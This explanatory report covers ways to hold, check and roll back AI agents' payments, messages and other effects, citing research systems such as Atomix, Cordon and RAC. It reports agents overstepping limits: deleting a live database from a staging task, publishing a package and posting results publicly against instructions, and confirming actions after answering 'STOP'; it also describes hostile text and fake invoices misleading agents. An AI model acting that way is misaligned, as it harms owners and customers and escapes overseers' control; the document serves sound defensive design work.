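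Making a test environment more realistic can make it more dangerous. A staging system with real email addresses can email real guests. Test data can also cause losses if a live system uses it. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight's response as too narrow because the firm changed the system involved but didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

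### Credentials and outside connections

An agent working in a staging environment can still reach the live system if it has a password for it. Techzine reported that PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task when it deleted the live database.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues that the limits on an agent's actions have to be outside the agent. In his design, the agent runs in an isolated environment, and the network blocks every route out except a single gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent can use and applies fixed rules to their use, such as allowing refunds only below a certain amount. These rules hold even if hostile text misleads the agent. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, and his example uses the company's products, but the principle doesn't depend on them.

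A rule at the gateway protects only against the problems its author anticipated. For instance, a maximum for each refund doesn't limit the total if the agent can issue a thousand refunds. Brooker's other example prevents this by adding a limit of one refund per order. He also warns that the permitted tools must not have unexpected side effects. The web request that leaked the guesthouse's door codes had such a side effect.

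Discarding a copy doesn't reverse what an agent has already sent through an outside connection. Wang and Zheng say that BranchFS doesn't roll back network traffic or effects on devices, and they suggest holding back outside effects until someone accepts the branch. They also acknowledge that some links inside a branch can lead to outside files that BranchFS doesn't protect.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services would have to change as well. Most are built for people, who make occasional, deliberate requests, while agents try many things at once and abandon most of them. The paper proposes that a service accept a label identifying the agent's task, let the agent create branches with little overhead, and be able to reverse everything done under that label. A hotel booking service built this way could let an agent try out a trip and then cancel every part of it together.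 With an ordinary service, the trial booking is real, and the hotel may turn away another guest because of it.

Published software and code are especially hard to take back, because other people can copy them within minutes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a model being tested in an environment mistakenly left connected to the internet published a software package, which then ran on 15 real systems. In the same month, OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted its results to a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub against instructions, and that other people had used them before the company closed the submission.

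Withdrawing a package or public code release stops new downloads from that source but doesn't remove the copies people already have. The publisher can release a corrected version and ask any users it can find to delete the old one, but it can't make them do so, and some may have passed the old version on or built it into their own software. The review before publication is therefore the last chance to discard the agent's work, even if all the earlier work was done on a copy.

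## Payments and messages: holding an action until it has been checked

A company can discard a test copy of its booking system, but it needs a bank or the recipient to return a payment that has reached someone else's account, and it can't take back an email that a guest has read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, says such effects often have "no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

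The usual remedy is to hold the payment or message until someone has checked it. Computer scientists adopted a similar one decades ago to protect systems from crashes.

### The output commit problem

When a computer in a network crashes, recovery software can return it to a saved state and repeat the work done since then. This is harder if the computer has already sent something outside the network. Suppose a booking system charges a guest €200, crashes, and restarts from a state it saved a minute earlier. The restored state has no record of the charge, so the system charges her again.

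*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) treats the outside world as a process that can't roll back or take part in a recovery. Before sending anything to this process, the system must make sure it can recover the state it is sending from, despite any later failure. Researchers call this the output commit problem, and the survey traces it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

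A patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a computer, B, with a page ready to print. The page depends on a message from computer A, which in turn depends on an input that A hasn't yet saved to disk. If B printed the page and A then crashed, A would lose the input, and the page would reflect something that the recovered system had no record of. B therefore holds the page while it checks two lists that every computer keeps, one of the inputs its own work depends on and one of the inputs that each computer has saved. When the second list covers everything the page depends on, B sends it to the printer. Meanwhile, the computers can keep exchanging messages, because they can all roll back.

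The patent makes an exception for a receiver that can treat a message as provisional. A database can start work on a request and wait for a final signal to commit or abort, so the sender doesn't have to hold the request back.

In crash recovery, the wait ends when the necessary data are safely on disk. This ensures that a record of what the system sent will survive a crash, but not that the system should have sent it. If an agent has saved the wrong account number, the system can recover perfectly and still pay the wrong person. Preventing that mistake requires checking whether the payment is correct, which usually takes much longer than writing to a disk.

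### Who can reverse a payment

Card payments have a provisional stage like the database's. When a guest books a room, the guesthouse can ask her bank to authorize €200, which reserves the amount on her card. The guesthouse collects the money only when it captures the payment, perhaps on the day she arrives. Before then it can cancel the authorization, and no money moves. But many online shops capture the payment immediately, so an agent that buys something can't count on this stage.

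After capture, the merchant can give a refund. If it refuses, the cardholder can dispute the payment, and her bank may take the money back through a chargeback. The merchant can submit documents in its defense. According to the payment company Adyen, cardholders generally have 120 days to start a dispute, and up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as travel booked long in advance.

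With a bank debit, a company collects money it is owed from the payer's account. Under the basic direct debit scheme in the euro area, the payer can get a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if she never authorized the debit. The separate scheme for business payers gives no refund of an authorized debit. In the United States, the rules of the ACH network, which handles most bank debits, generally give a bank 60 days to return an unauthorized debit from a consumer's account, but usually only two banking days for a business account.

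A wire transfer is much harder to reverse. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most US wires between businesses. Once the receiving bank has accepted an order, the sender generally needs that bank's agreement to cancel it, even if she sent the same payment twice. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payer generally can't revoke an immediate payment order once her bank has received it. If she gave the wrong account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it doesn't have to succeed.

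Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin have no bank that can reverse a payment. Once the network has confirmed a payment, the sender can normally get the money back only if the recipient returns it.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | For how long | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorization before capture | The merchant | Until capture or expiry, often about a week | The customer, who can't spend the reserved amount |
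| Card payment after capture | The merchant, or the cardholder's bank through a chargeback | Generally 120 days to start a dispute, sometimes up to 540 | The merchant, if it gives a refund or loses the dispute |
| Euro direct debit, basic scheme | The payer's bank, at the payer's request | Eight weeks, or 13 months if unauthorized | The company that collected the money |
| Wire transfer | The receiving bank or the recipient, if they agree | No general right after acceptance | The payer, unless the money comes back |
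| Confirmed Bitcoin payment | The recipient | No right to reversal | The payer, unless the recipient returns it |

A long chargeback period doesn't help a payer who lacks valid grounds, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. If the guesthouse's agent orders 400 towels instead of 40 and the shop delivers 400, the shop has filled the order correctly, and the manager has to rely on it accepting returns.

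Disputing the payment as unauthorized may not work either. For US consumer accounts, Regulation E generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it access to her account, unless she had already told her bank that this person could no longer use it. The rule was written for people, so it is less clear how it applies to a software agent. An owner who gave an agent her login can't count on the bank to cover losses from the agent's mistakes.

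### The UK's power to delay a payment

A UK bank can sometimes hold a payment its customer has already ordered. Normally it must get the money to the payee's account by the end of the next business day, according to the RPC, a committee that reviews the government's impact assessments. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have allowed a longer delay when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The power covers authorized payments in sterling within the UK, but not payments the payee initiates, such as direct debits.

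Suppose an agent orders a payment on Thursday morning and there are no public holidays. The bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds for suspicion. By then it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from her, unless that would be unlawful. It can use the delay only to contact her or others, such as the police, to find out whether to make the payment. The delay must end by the end of the following Wednesday, the fourth business day after the order.

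In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains how banks should use this power. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because even customers with regular habits sometimes make one. The bank must pay as soon as it has established that it should, and can't just wait for the fourth day. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious at the deadline but had learned nothing more. The FCA answered that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. The bank must therefore either make the payment or refuse it, and if it refuses, it must notify the payer by the end of the fourth business day.

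This power could help when a criminal deceives an agent with a fake invoice. It wouldn't help if the agent paid a genuine bill twice or added a zero to the amount, because nobody would have committed fraud. Banks also don't have to use it, as the FCA noted in its consultation. A customer who falls for a fraud may be able to claim reimbursement, capped at £85,000 according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. An owner who wants protection from her agent's honest mistakes needs to set up her own hold on its payments.

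### What agent payment schemes ask for

Companies have begun to build payment schemes for agents, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. If she is present, she signs a record of the exact items and price before the agent pays. If she expects to be away, she can sign instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy when it finds something that meets them.

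A user who signs the final cart approves a particular purchase before it is made. Advance instructions limit what the agent may buy, but nobody has to check the actual item before the payment is made. An agent with permission to spend €150 on a hotel room in Lyon could book a nonrefundable room for the wrong weekend if the instructions didn't fix the date.

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, introduced their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. The buyer confirms the purchase, and the agent passes the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A stolen token is therefore worth much less than a stolen card number.

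These records can show a bank who agreed to what, which should make disputes easier to settle, but they don't create a new right to get money back. A signed record of an order for 400 towels might even weaken the manager's case by showing that she approved it.

### Delaying, recalling, deleting and correcting messages

Gmail's "Undo Send" feature holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and the user can cancel during that time. This suits a person who notices a missing attachment right after pressing "Send", but not a reviewer who looks at an agent's work hours later. If the review delay averages four hours and follows the exponential distribution used earlier, the chance of a decision within 30 seconds is about 0.2%. The delay is also built into Gmail's own apps, so an agent that sends mail through the programming interface doesn't get it.

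A sender who recalls a message is trying to remove it after delivery, which requires some control over the recipient's mailbox. Microsoft Outlook offers recall only when both people have accounts in the same organization. The guesthouse manager might recall an email to her receptionist, but not one to a guest.

Chat services often allow deletion for longer, because one company runs the service for everybody in the conversation. WhatsApp lets a sender delete a message for all participants until a little over two days after sending it. As with the phone number that the guesthouse agent posted in a chat, deletion prevents the harm only if nobody has seen the message.

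Deleting a message can make matters worse. Suppose a guest reads that her booking is closed, and the manager then deletes the message. The guest still thinks she has lost her room, and now she can't show anyone what the guesthouse wrote. Instead of trying to recall the original, the manager should immediately send a correction that says "Your booking is still valid", so that it reaches the guest before she books another hotel.

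A correction doesn't help if the message disclosed a secret, such as a guest's medical details. The manager can still ask the recipient to delete the details and not pass them on, which may limit further harm.

A check before sending can be simple. In an example from IT Brew, the consultant CJ Combs set up a scheduling agent for a sales team. The agent could have invited the wrong person to a meeting, so Combs made it show an employee the proposed schedule and ask "Are you sure?" first.

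### From request to release

Suppose the guesthouse agent wants to pay a laundry €640 for invoice 2207. A hold on the payment works like this:

1. The agent requests the payment. The software puts it in a queue and answers that it is "held", not "paid". Otherwise the agent might go on to tell the laundry that the money is on its way.
2. The queue entry records the payee, account number, amount, invoice and deadline, along with where the agent found each of them.
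3. The manager compares the request with the invoice and approves, changes or rejects it.
4. If she approves, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed and sends the payment once. If she rejects it, the software cancels the request and tells the agent, so that the agent doesn't keep waiting or simply try again.

The agent must not be able to release a held payment itself. The program that holds the requests should have the bank login, and the agent should have access only to the queue. Similarly, instructing an agent to save every email as a draft isn't a hold if the agent also has permission to send.

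The facts can change while a request waits in a queue, a problem that immediate approval mostly avoids. The manager might approve the €640 on Monday, and the agent might replace the laundry's account number on Tuesday after reading a fraudulent email. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents software that ties each approval to the source of the request, the current data and the version of the agent's plan, and allows it to be used only once. After any relevant change, the agent needs a new approval. The software also collects the changes an operation makes and compares them with what the person approved, in case the operation has hidden effects.

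The single-use rule matters after a crash. *Always-On Agents* warns that an agent may repeat a payment when it restarts, or use a permission it has already used up. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number, so the bank can recognize and ignore a second copy. The survey also recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the manager later finds that one email changed three suppliers' account numbers, she can use these links to find the payments that relied on it.

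The information a reviewer sees before deciding can matter as much as the time she has. *SEAM* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate software through its screens. The researchers paused runs just before the agent confirmed an action, asked it to answer "SUBMIT" or "STOP", and then let it continue. Asking this reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and the completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

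Most of the benefit came from cases where the decisive fact was on the page in front of the agent, and in those cases harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. If the agent had read the fact several screens earlier, in the email that requested the work, the question made almost no difference. Agents also sometimes confirmed the action after answering "STOP", as they did in 14 of 66 such cases in one setting.

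The researchers tested AI models, not human reviewers, but a person who sees only the payment form lacks the same evidence. The form might show a valid account number, while an email from last week says the laundry has closed that account. The queue should therefore show the email next to the payment. Since an agent can ignore its own answer, a separate program should enforce the decision.

### What happens when the deadline passes

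A hold needs a rule for requests that nobody decides on in time. The software can either carry them out (release by default) or drop them (cancellation by default). Only cancellation by default guarantees that a person approved every action that goes ahead, though that person may have clicked "approve" without reading the request.

The earlier example of a $1,000 mistake shows how much the rule can matter. Reviewers notice 80% of mistakes and take an average of four hours to decide. A hold prevents all the harm of a mistake that they catch, because the action hasn't happened yet. If p is the chance of a decision before the deadline, the average remaining loss is

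- with release by default: $1,000 × (1 − 0.8 × p)
- with cancellation by default: $1,000 × 0.2 × p

With cancellation by default, a mistake goes through only if a reviewer decides in time and misses it.

| Length of hold | Average loss with release by default | Average loss with cancellation by default | Good actions left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $823 | $44 | 78% |
| 24 hours | $202 | $200 | About 0.2% |

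The $44 is less impressive than it looks because the software would also cancel 78% of the good actions. With a 24-hour hold, whether unreviewed actions are released or cancelled by default makes little difference on average. It matters a great deal on a day when the reviewer is ill, because the default then decides whether every held action goes through or is stopped.

Neither rule is always better. Let h be the share of undecided requests that are harmful, L the harm each of these would do, and C the cost of cancelling a good one. Release by default costs less if

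h × L < (1 − h) × C

Suppose 1% of the guesthouse's payments are wrong and cancelling a correct one leads to a €20 late fee. If a wrong payment loses €1,000, releasing an undecided request costs €10 on average and cancelling it costs €19.80, so release is cheaper. If a wrong payment loses €10,000, releasing costs €100 on average, so cancellation is cheaper. The manager could reasonably make release the default for small bills and cancellation the default for large ones.

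These averages assume that nobody exploits the rule. A criminal who knows that undecided payments go out after 24 hours has a reason to send a fake invoice on Saturday, or to flood the queue with harmless requests so the manager doesn't reach the fraudulent one in time.

The UK rules for suspicious payments avoid both defaults by requiring the bank to decide. This works because banks have staff to make these decisions and duties to their customers. A small company can come closer to this by passing an undecided request to a second person before the deadline. It can also remind the reviewer early, but the default still applies if the reviewer misses the reminder.

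### The cost of checking 600 actions a day

If a company's agents request 600 payments and messages a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 30 hours. One person reviewing for seven hours a day can check 140. Each day, the other 460 would go out unchecked if the system releases actions by default, or never go out if it cancels them by default.

The company could hire four more reviewers. If it asked one person to check all 600 actions in seven hours, she would have 42 seconds for each and would probably approve many of them without really checking them. Most companies would do better to hold fewer actions.

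Payments are easy to limit by amount. A company might let the agent pay up to €50 without a hold, but as with refunds, it also needs a limit on the total. An amount limit doesn't work for messages, since even a two-line email can disclose a password.

Limits by recipient work for both payments and messages. The software can release messages to colleagues and hold those to outsiders, or pay known suppliers and hold payments to new ones. For payments, it should check the supplier's account number as well as the name, because a fake invoice often pairs a familiar name with a new account. A message to a known recipient can still be unsafe. For example, the guesthouse's cleaning firm should receive the cleaning schedule but not the guests' passport scans.

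A company can also hold any action that is out of the ordinary, such as the first payment to an account, an unusually large order or a type of message that the agent hasn't sent before. The FCA's distinction between unusual and suspicious is useful here. A new supplier is a reason to check the payment but not to refuse it, because a company that cancels everything unfamiliar will have trouble buying from anyone new.

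Software can make some of these decisions more carefully than a fixed limit allows. *SafeCommit* (2026) proposes that an agent act only if the action would be safe in all of a set of plausible situations. Suppose the laundry's latest invoice has a new account number. The laundry may have changed banks, or a criminal may have altered the invoice. Payment is safe only if the laundry changed banks, so the agent has to find evidence that rules out fraud, for example by checking the laundry's contract. If it can't, it takes a cautious option such as asking the manager. This protects the company only if the set includes the actual situation. The method has a working implementation, but it has not yet been tested with realistic agents that handle files, messages and office work.

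Suppose the company's limits reduce the 600 actions to 60 that need a person, so review takes three hours. If six of the 600 are harmful and five of those are among the 60, a reviewer who notices 80% of mistakes will stop four on average. Checking all 600 with the same care would stop 4.8, but it would take another 27 hours a day. At €30 an hour, that costs €810, or about €1,010 for each additional mistake prevented, which is worth paying only if the average mistake does more harm than that. The company can estimate these numbers by checking a random sample of the actions that its limits let through.

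### When waiting does harm

Holding a payment can cause harm. Some firms that answered the FCA's consultation described a customer who thinks she has paid a shop. The shop hasn't received the money, so it assumes she has cancelled and doesn't release the goods, and the payment arrives days later. Under the UK rules, a bank that delays a payment must cover the resulting interest and charges, including a third party's late fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

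A company that holds its own agent's payments can't make a bank cover losses caused by the delay. If the guesthouse's boiler fails on Saturday and the repair firm wants a €100 deposit, holding the payment until Monday could cost far more than €100. Messages can be urgent too, as when a guest arrives at 11 p.m. and needs the new door code immediately.

The manager can approve narrow actions in advance for urgent cases. She might let the agent pay a deposit of up to €150 to either of two repair firms, or send the current door code to the phone number on that night's booking. Because she has checked the rule but not each use of it, the agent could still send the code to a stranger if the guest typed the wrong number, but the limits keep the possible harm small enough to accept.

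An agent can also abuse an exception for urgency, or someone else can trick the agent into using it. Fraudsters often claim that a payment can't wait. The exception should depend on facts that the software can check, such as tonight's arrivals in the booking system, rather than on the word "urgent" in an email.

### Is a hold just prior approval?

If a held action needs a person's decision before release, the hold replaces after-the-fact review with prior approval. A reviewer who reads a held email, like a developer who reads an agent's code before its release, is deciding on an effect that hasn't happened yet. Her review can therefore stop the email from being sent, but it also has the weaknesses of prior approval, including fatigue and delay.

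Holding actions for later review still has advantages over approving each tool call as the agent makes it. The reviewer sees the exact message, not just a plan to write one. She can read 20 messages together and notice that two contradict each other. The agent can keep working after each request if its next steps don't depend on the answer.

The objection is only partly right when held actions are released by default. An action that goes out because nobody answered has not been approved. The company has given its reviewers a window for stopping the action, much like an undo window, except that it closes before the action takes effect.

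In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect systems that let people intervene in an agent's actions, or roll them back, to be useful immediately, even if few others adopt them. One of their rollback examples is a change to a company's internal data, which the company can reverse by itself. Rolling back a payment to a supplier requires the supplier or a bank to cooperate. But the company can hold the payment by itself, because the money stays in its account until it releases the payment.

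## Treating an agent's whole task as one transaction

A hold gives a company time to check a payment or message, but the reviewer may still miss the problem if the evidence is in something the agent did ten steps earlier. Several research groups therefore want to approve or undo an agent's task as a whole. They borrow the idea from database transactions, in which either all the steps take effect at the commit or none do.

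### When every step looks ordinary

An agent can leak a secret through routine steps, such as summarizing a log for a team chat. Suppose its message says "the server rejected bluebird42". This is harmless if bluebird42 is a device name, but if it is a password from the log, everyone in the chat now has it. A filter that checks only the message can't distinguish these cases because the text is identical.

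Chen and colleagues make this point generally. Every safeguard has access to only part of a run. If a harmful run and a harmless one are identical in that part, the safeguard has to treat them the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. Checking the message more carefully doesn't help, because the safeguard needs information about where "bluebird42" came from.

Judging calls one at a time also causes problems when a task fails halfway. An agent that books a hotel and then can't get a flight has made no mistake in either call, but the traveler is paying for a room she can't use.

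### Sagas

A database could keep every change provisional until the whole task is finished. But a long task would then tie up the data it uses, and shorter tasks would have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits by itself. Every step except the last has a compensating step, C, that makes up for it. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

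- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if every step succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the step after Tⱼ fails

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent has booked a room and then added an airport transfer to that booking, it should cancel the transfer before it cancels the room.

Other people can see each step as soon as it commits, even if the saga later cancels it. A saga also can't undo a sent email. A single email can safely go at the end, because the last step needs no compensation, but a task with two emails has no safe place for the first one.

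### Booking a trip with Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines sagas with holds in a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies which data a call touches and whether its effect can be undone. The program carries out reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones, such as emails and bank transfers, until the transaction commits. It can also postpone changes to local files.

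In the paper's example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. If everything succeeds, the run goes like this:

1. The agent requests the reservations. Atomix makes them immediately and returns the real confirmation numbers, which the agent may need for its next step.
2. The agent requests the email. Atomix keeps it and answers that the email is queued.
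3. Once no calls are still running, the software that manages the agent seals the transaction, which means that nobody can add anything to it. If a late effect turns up anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction.
4. Atomix waits for any earlier work on the same reservations to finish. It then checks whether the information the agent relied on has changed. If it has, Atomix aborts and the agent tries again with the new information.
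5. Atomix commits the transaction, which makes the reservations final and releases the email.

Suppose the agent has reserved the hotel but the flight reservation fails. Atomix aborts the transaction, cancels the hotel reservation and discards any queued email, so the traveler doesn't get a confirmation for a canceled trip. If the hotel charges a cancellation fee, Atomix reports it to the operator as unresolved.

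The fourth step matters when several agents work on the same data. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with agents that tried to cancel an order while others changed its delivery address. Locking the order during each call didn't prevent conflicts, because an agent released the lock between reading the order and changing it. With four agents, there were an average of 4.9 conflicting changes per run. With Atomix, there were none in 100 runs. Holding the lock for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but agents had to wait for each other even when they were working on different orders.

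### Recovery from faults

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues ran an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 30 customer service tasks from τ-bench, which simulates a shop. They made 30% of the tool calls go wrong. In some of these, the tool did its work but the agent got an error message, so it couldn't tell whether the order had changed. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unrepaired effects.

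With Atomix, the agent achieved this in 17 of the 30 tasks (57%). With six alternatives, including saga-style compensation and no protection, it did so in 0% to 7% of tasks. With checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the interrupted work, it did so in 16 tasks (53%), a statistical tie with Atomix. The two methods also tied in a larger comparison with 114 runs per method and a 10% fault rate.

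Atomix's large lead over the other alternatives depends on the type of fault. When faults came in bursts that affected about 12% of calls, Atomix reached 67% and an agent with no protection reached 60%. In tests on websites and desktop programs with a 30% fault rate, one alternative that combines locks, a log and rollback came within ten percentage points of Atomix. The researchers built all the alternatives themselves as simplified versions of known methods, so the results don't show how commercial products would perform.

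Another test ran each method on 500 cases in which the task was aborted after the agent had asked to send an email. None of those emails should have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two alternatives set up to hold email | 0 each |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

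Every method also sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. But its safety seems to have come from holding the email, since the two alternatives that also did this were just as safe. Mohammadi and colleagues claim that Atomix is more convenient than those two. An Atomix adapter took 17 lines of code, while the alternatives needed 30 and 50 lines for each tool.

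### Restoring the agent's memory doesn't restore the world

Checkpoint replay did well at completing tasks but sent 200 unwanted emails, all after a tool failed or timed out. It returned the agent to a saved state and repeated the work, including sending the email. This is the same output commit problem the crashed booking system had, because restoring a checkpoint can remove an email from the agent's memory but can't take it back from the recipient.

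The opposite mismatch can also occur. If someone cancels a hotel reservation but the agent's notes still list it, the agent may book a taxi to that hotel the following week. Recovery therefore has to correct both the outside effect and the agent's record of it.

Few researchers seem to have worked on this. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and found none that reports how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it took. The survey searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the small number probably isn't due to a lack of searching. However, its coverage isn't exhaustive, and it presents its counts as estimates.

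### Checking what the whole task would do

Atomix can hold the outage summary until the agent finishes, but by itself it has no basis for rejecting the summary. Chen and colleagues designed their system, Cordon, to examine a task's content before committing it.

While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a provisional copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else sees them. Cordon queues messages and other outside effects. It also records which results the agent used for each later step, including that the summary came from the log and the chat message came from the summary.

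When the task ends, Cordon checks all of it against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. If it passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the queued effects. Otherwise it discards both. In the outage example, Cordon can trace the message back to a log that contains a secret, and it blocks the message because the agent has no permission to send secrets to the chat. This works even if the summary rewords or encodes the password. But a summary that leaves out the password still comes from the same log, so Cordon may also block a message the engineers need.

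The provisional copy can also show what a command does. In one of the paper's cases, an agent looking into a checkout problem reads a setup note and runs an ordinary-looking helper command, which adds text to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Cordon finds the change in the copy and blocks it before it reaches the real file. In another case, a cleanup command stays inside the folder it is allowed to use but deletes more files than the policy permits.

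Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. An unprotected agent carried out the effect in all 45. Cordon stopped it every time, while adapted versions of existing defenses stopped it in 14 workflows before the commit, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26.

The researchers built both the workflows and the adapted defenses, and they chose risks that become visible when a system looks at the whole task. This favors Cordon, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. Cordon doesn't seem to have succeeded by blocking everything, though, since agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it on samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks.

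Stopping an action for a person to review also helps only if that person decides well. When the researchers ran the 45 workflows and granted every approval request, Cordon made 45 requests. A tired employee who did the same would have let the risky actions through.

For local files, Cordon's record of the task worked better than general undo commands. In all 15 trials where an agent did something wrong, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands failed in all 15, mainly because they left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. With an added command to delete those files, Git succeeded in 12.

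### Who chooses the compensating step

In a fixed business process, a programmer can write the compensating steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the programmer can't know which ones will need undoing or in what order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each call the agent makes. If a call fails, the software first retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes backward through the log and compensates for every completed call. To undo a flight booking, for example, it finds the confirmation number in the log and passes it to the airline's cancellation tool.

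The software looks for the right compensating tool in the developer's settings and in the tool's own description. It uses the language model only if it finds nothing there. Perera and colleagues criticize SagaLLM, a system that Edward Chang and Longling Geng presented in 2025, for relying on the model much more heavily. SagaLLM has the model plan the task, write the code, choose the compensating tools and work out their inputs. A mistake in any of these steps can leave effects in place or undo the wrong thing.

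SagaLLM also makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. But in one test without the usual limits, it went through ten rounds of planning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

The comparison has weaknesses. The published SagaLLM code didn't run properly, and its developers didn't reply to a request for help, so Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves. In most of their tests, RAC also used the model to find the compensating tools. The tests are therefore better evidence of the value of keeping a log than of the danger of letting a model choose.

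Even with a log, recovery often failed on a hard task. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC recovered in two of three attempts and SagaLLM in one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both systems failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that neither guarantees a clean recovery.

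RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. Printing can't be undone, and an error every time the agent printed something would disrupt ordinary work. But the same rule could treat sending an email as having no side effects, since most email can't be unsent. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats unknown tools as irreversible, which is safer but leads to more requests for approval.

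A recovery system also needs permission to run the compensating step. A company might allow its agent to book hotels but not to cancel bookings, so the system couldn't undo a booking even with the correct cancellation step defined. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule allowing an action should also allow its compensation if the conditions for the action no longer hold. The paper acknowledges that rollback is the part of its design furthest beyond what current software can do.

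### Why several outside effects can't go out all or nothing

Suppose the guesthouse agent has to wire €2,000 to a tour operator and email a group of guests that their tour is confirmed. Atomix would hold both actions until the commit and then release them one after the other. If the email goes first and the bank then rejects the wire, the guests have a confirmation for a tour that nobody has paid for. In the reverse order, a failed email would mean the guesthouse has paid for a tour the guests don't know about.

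Databases avoid this with a two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator asks every participant to prepare its part of the transaction. A participant that agrees must be able to finish or cancel its part later. In the second phase, the coordinator tells all participants to finish if they all agreed, or to cancel if any refused.

A card authorization comes close to this, but email has no comparable stage. A mail server normally delivers a message once it accepts it, without waiting for a second signal. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software placed on top of such tools can ensure that several of their effects either all happen or none do, so the tools would have to change. If the second of two effects keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which one went out and which didn't.

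The manager can still choose the less harmful order. Paying first is usually better here, because she can phone the guests if the email fails, while a false confirmation could lead them to buy train tickets.

### What these systems depend on

A transaction covers only the calls that pass through the system managing it. An agent that finds a token and sends a request directly to a provider, as PocketOS's agent did, can bypass Atomix or Cordon. A company using either system therefore has to block other routes to its live systems. Cordon rejects tools whose effects it can't determine, or records that they fall outside its protection.

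Atomix also depends on correct tool descriptions. Putting email in the wrong class caused it to send 300 of the 500 unwanted messages. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made the adapters' descriptions of the affected data too narrow, and Atomix allowed conflicting changes in 66 of 200 cases.

Compensation can fail even if the developer chose the right tool, for example because the hotel's website is down or the cancellation deadline has passed. If each of three cancellations works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all three work in only about 86% of cases. Other agents make recovery harder still. If a second agent has already arranged a dinner at the hotel, cancelling the room leaves the dinner in place. *Five-Plane* notes that rolling back one agent's work may require coordination with the others. (Its own design doesn't remove that difficulty.)

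Finally, a task can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. When the guesthouse agent deleted 412 bookings, every call succeeded, so a saga would not have compensated for any of them. Under the stricter definition in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), an agent's task commits only if it meets the required conditions, and otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for its effects. A condition such as "delete only stays that have ended" would have protected the nine wedding guests, but only if someone had thought to set it beforehand. Atomix leaves such conditions to its users, who can add their own check just before the commit.

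### Where a person fits

The best time for a human to review the task is also just before the commit. She can see the dates, the prices and the text of the email together, and notice that the agent has booked the hotel for the wrong week. If she rejects the task, the system cancels the reservations and discards the email. She reviews the reservations after the agent has made them, but the email needs her approval before the system sends it.

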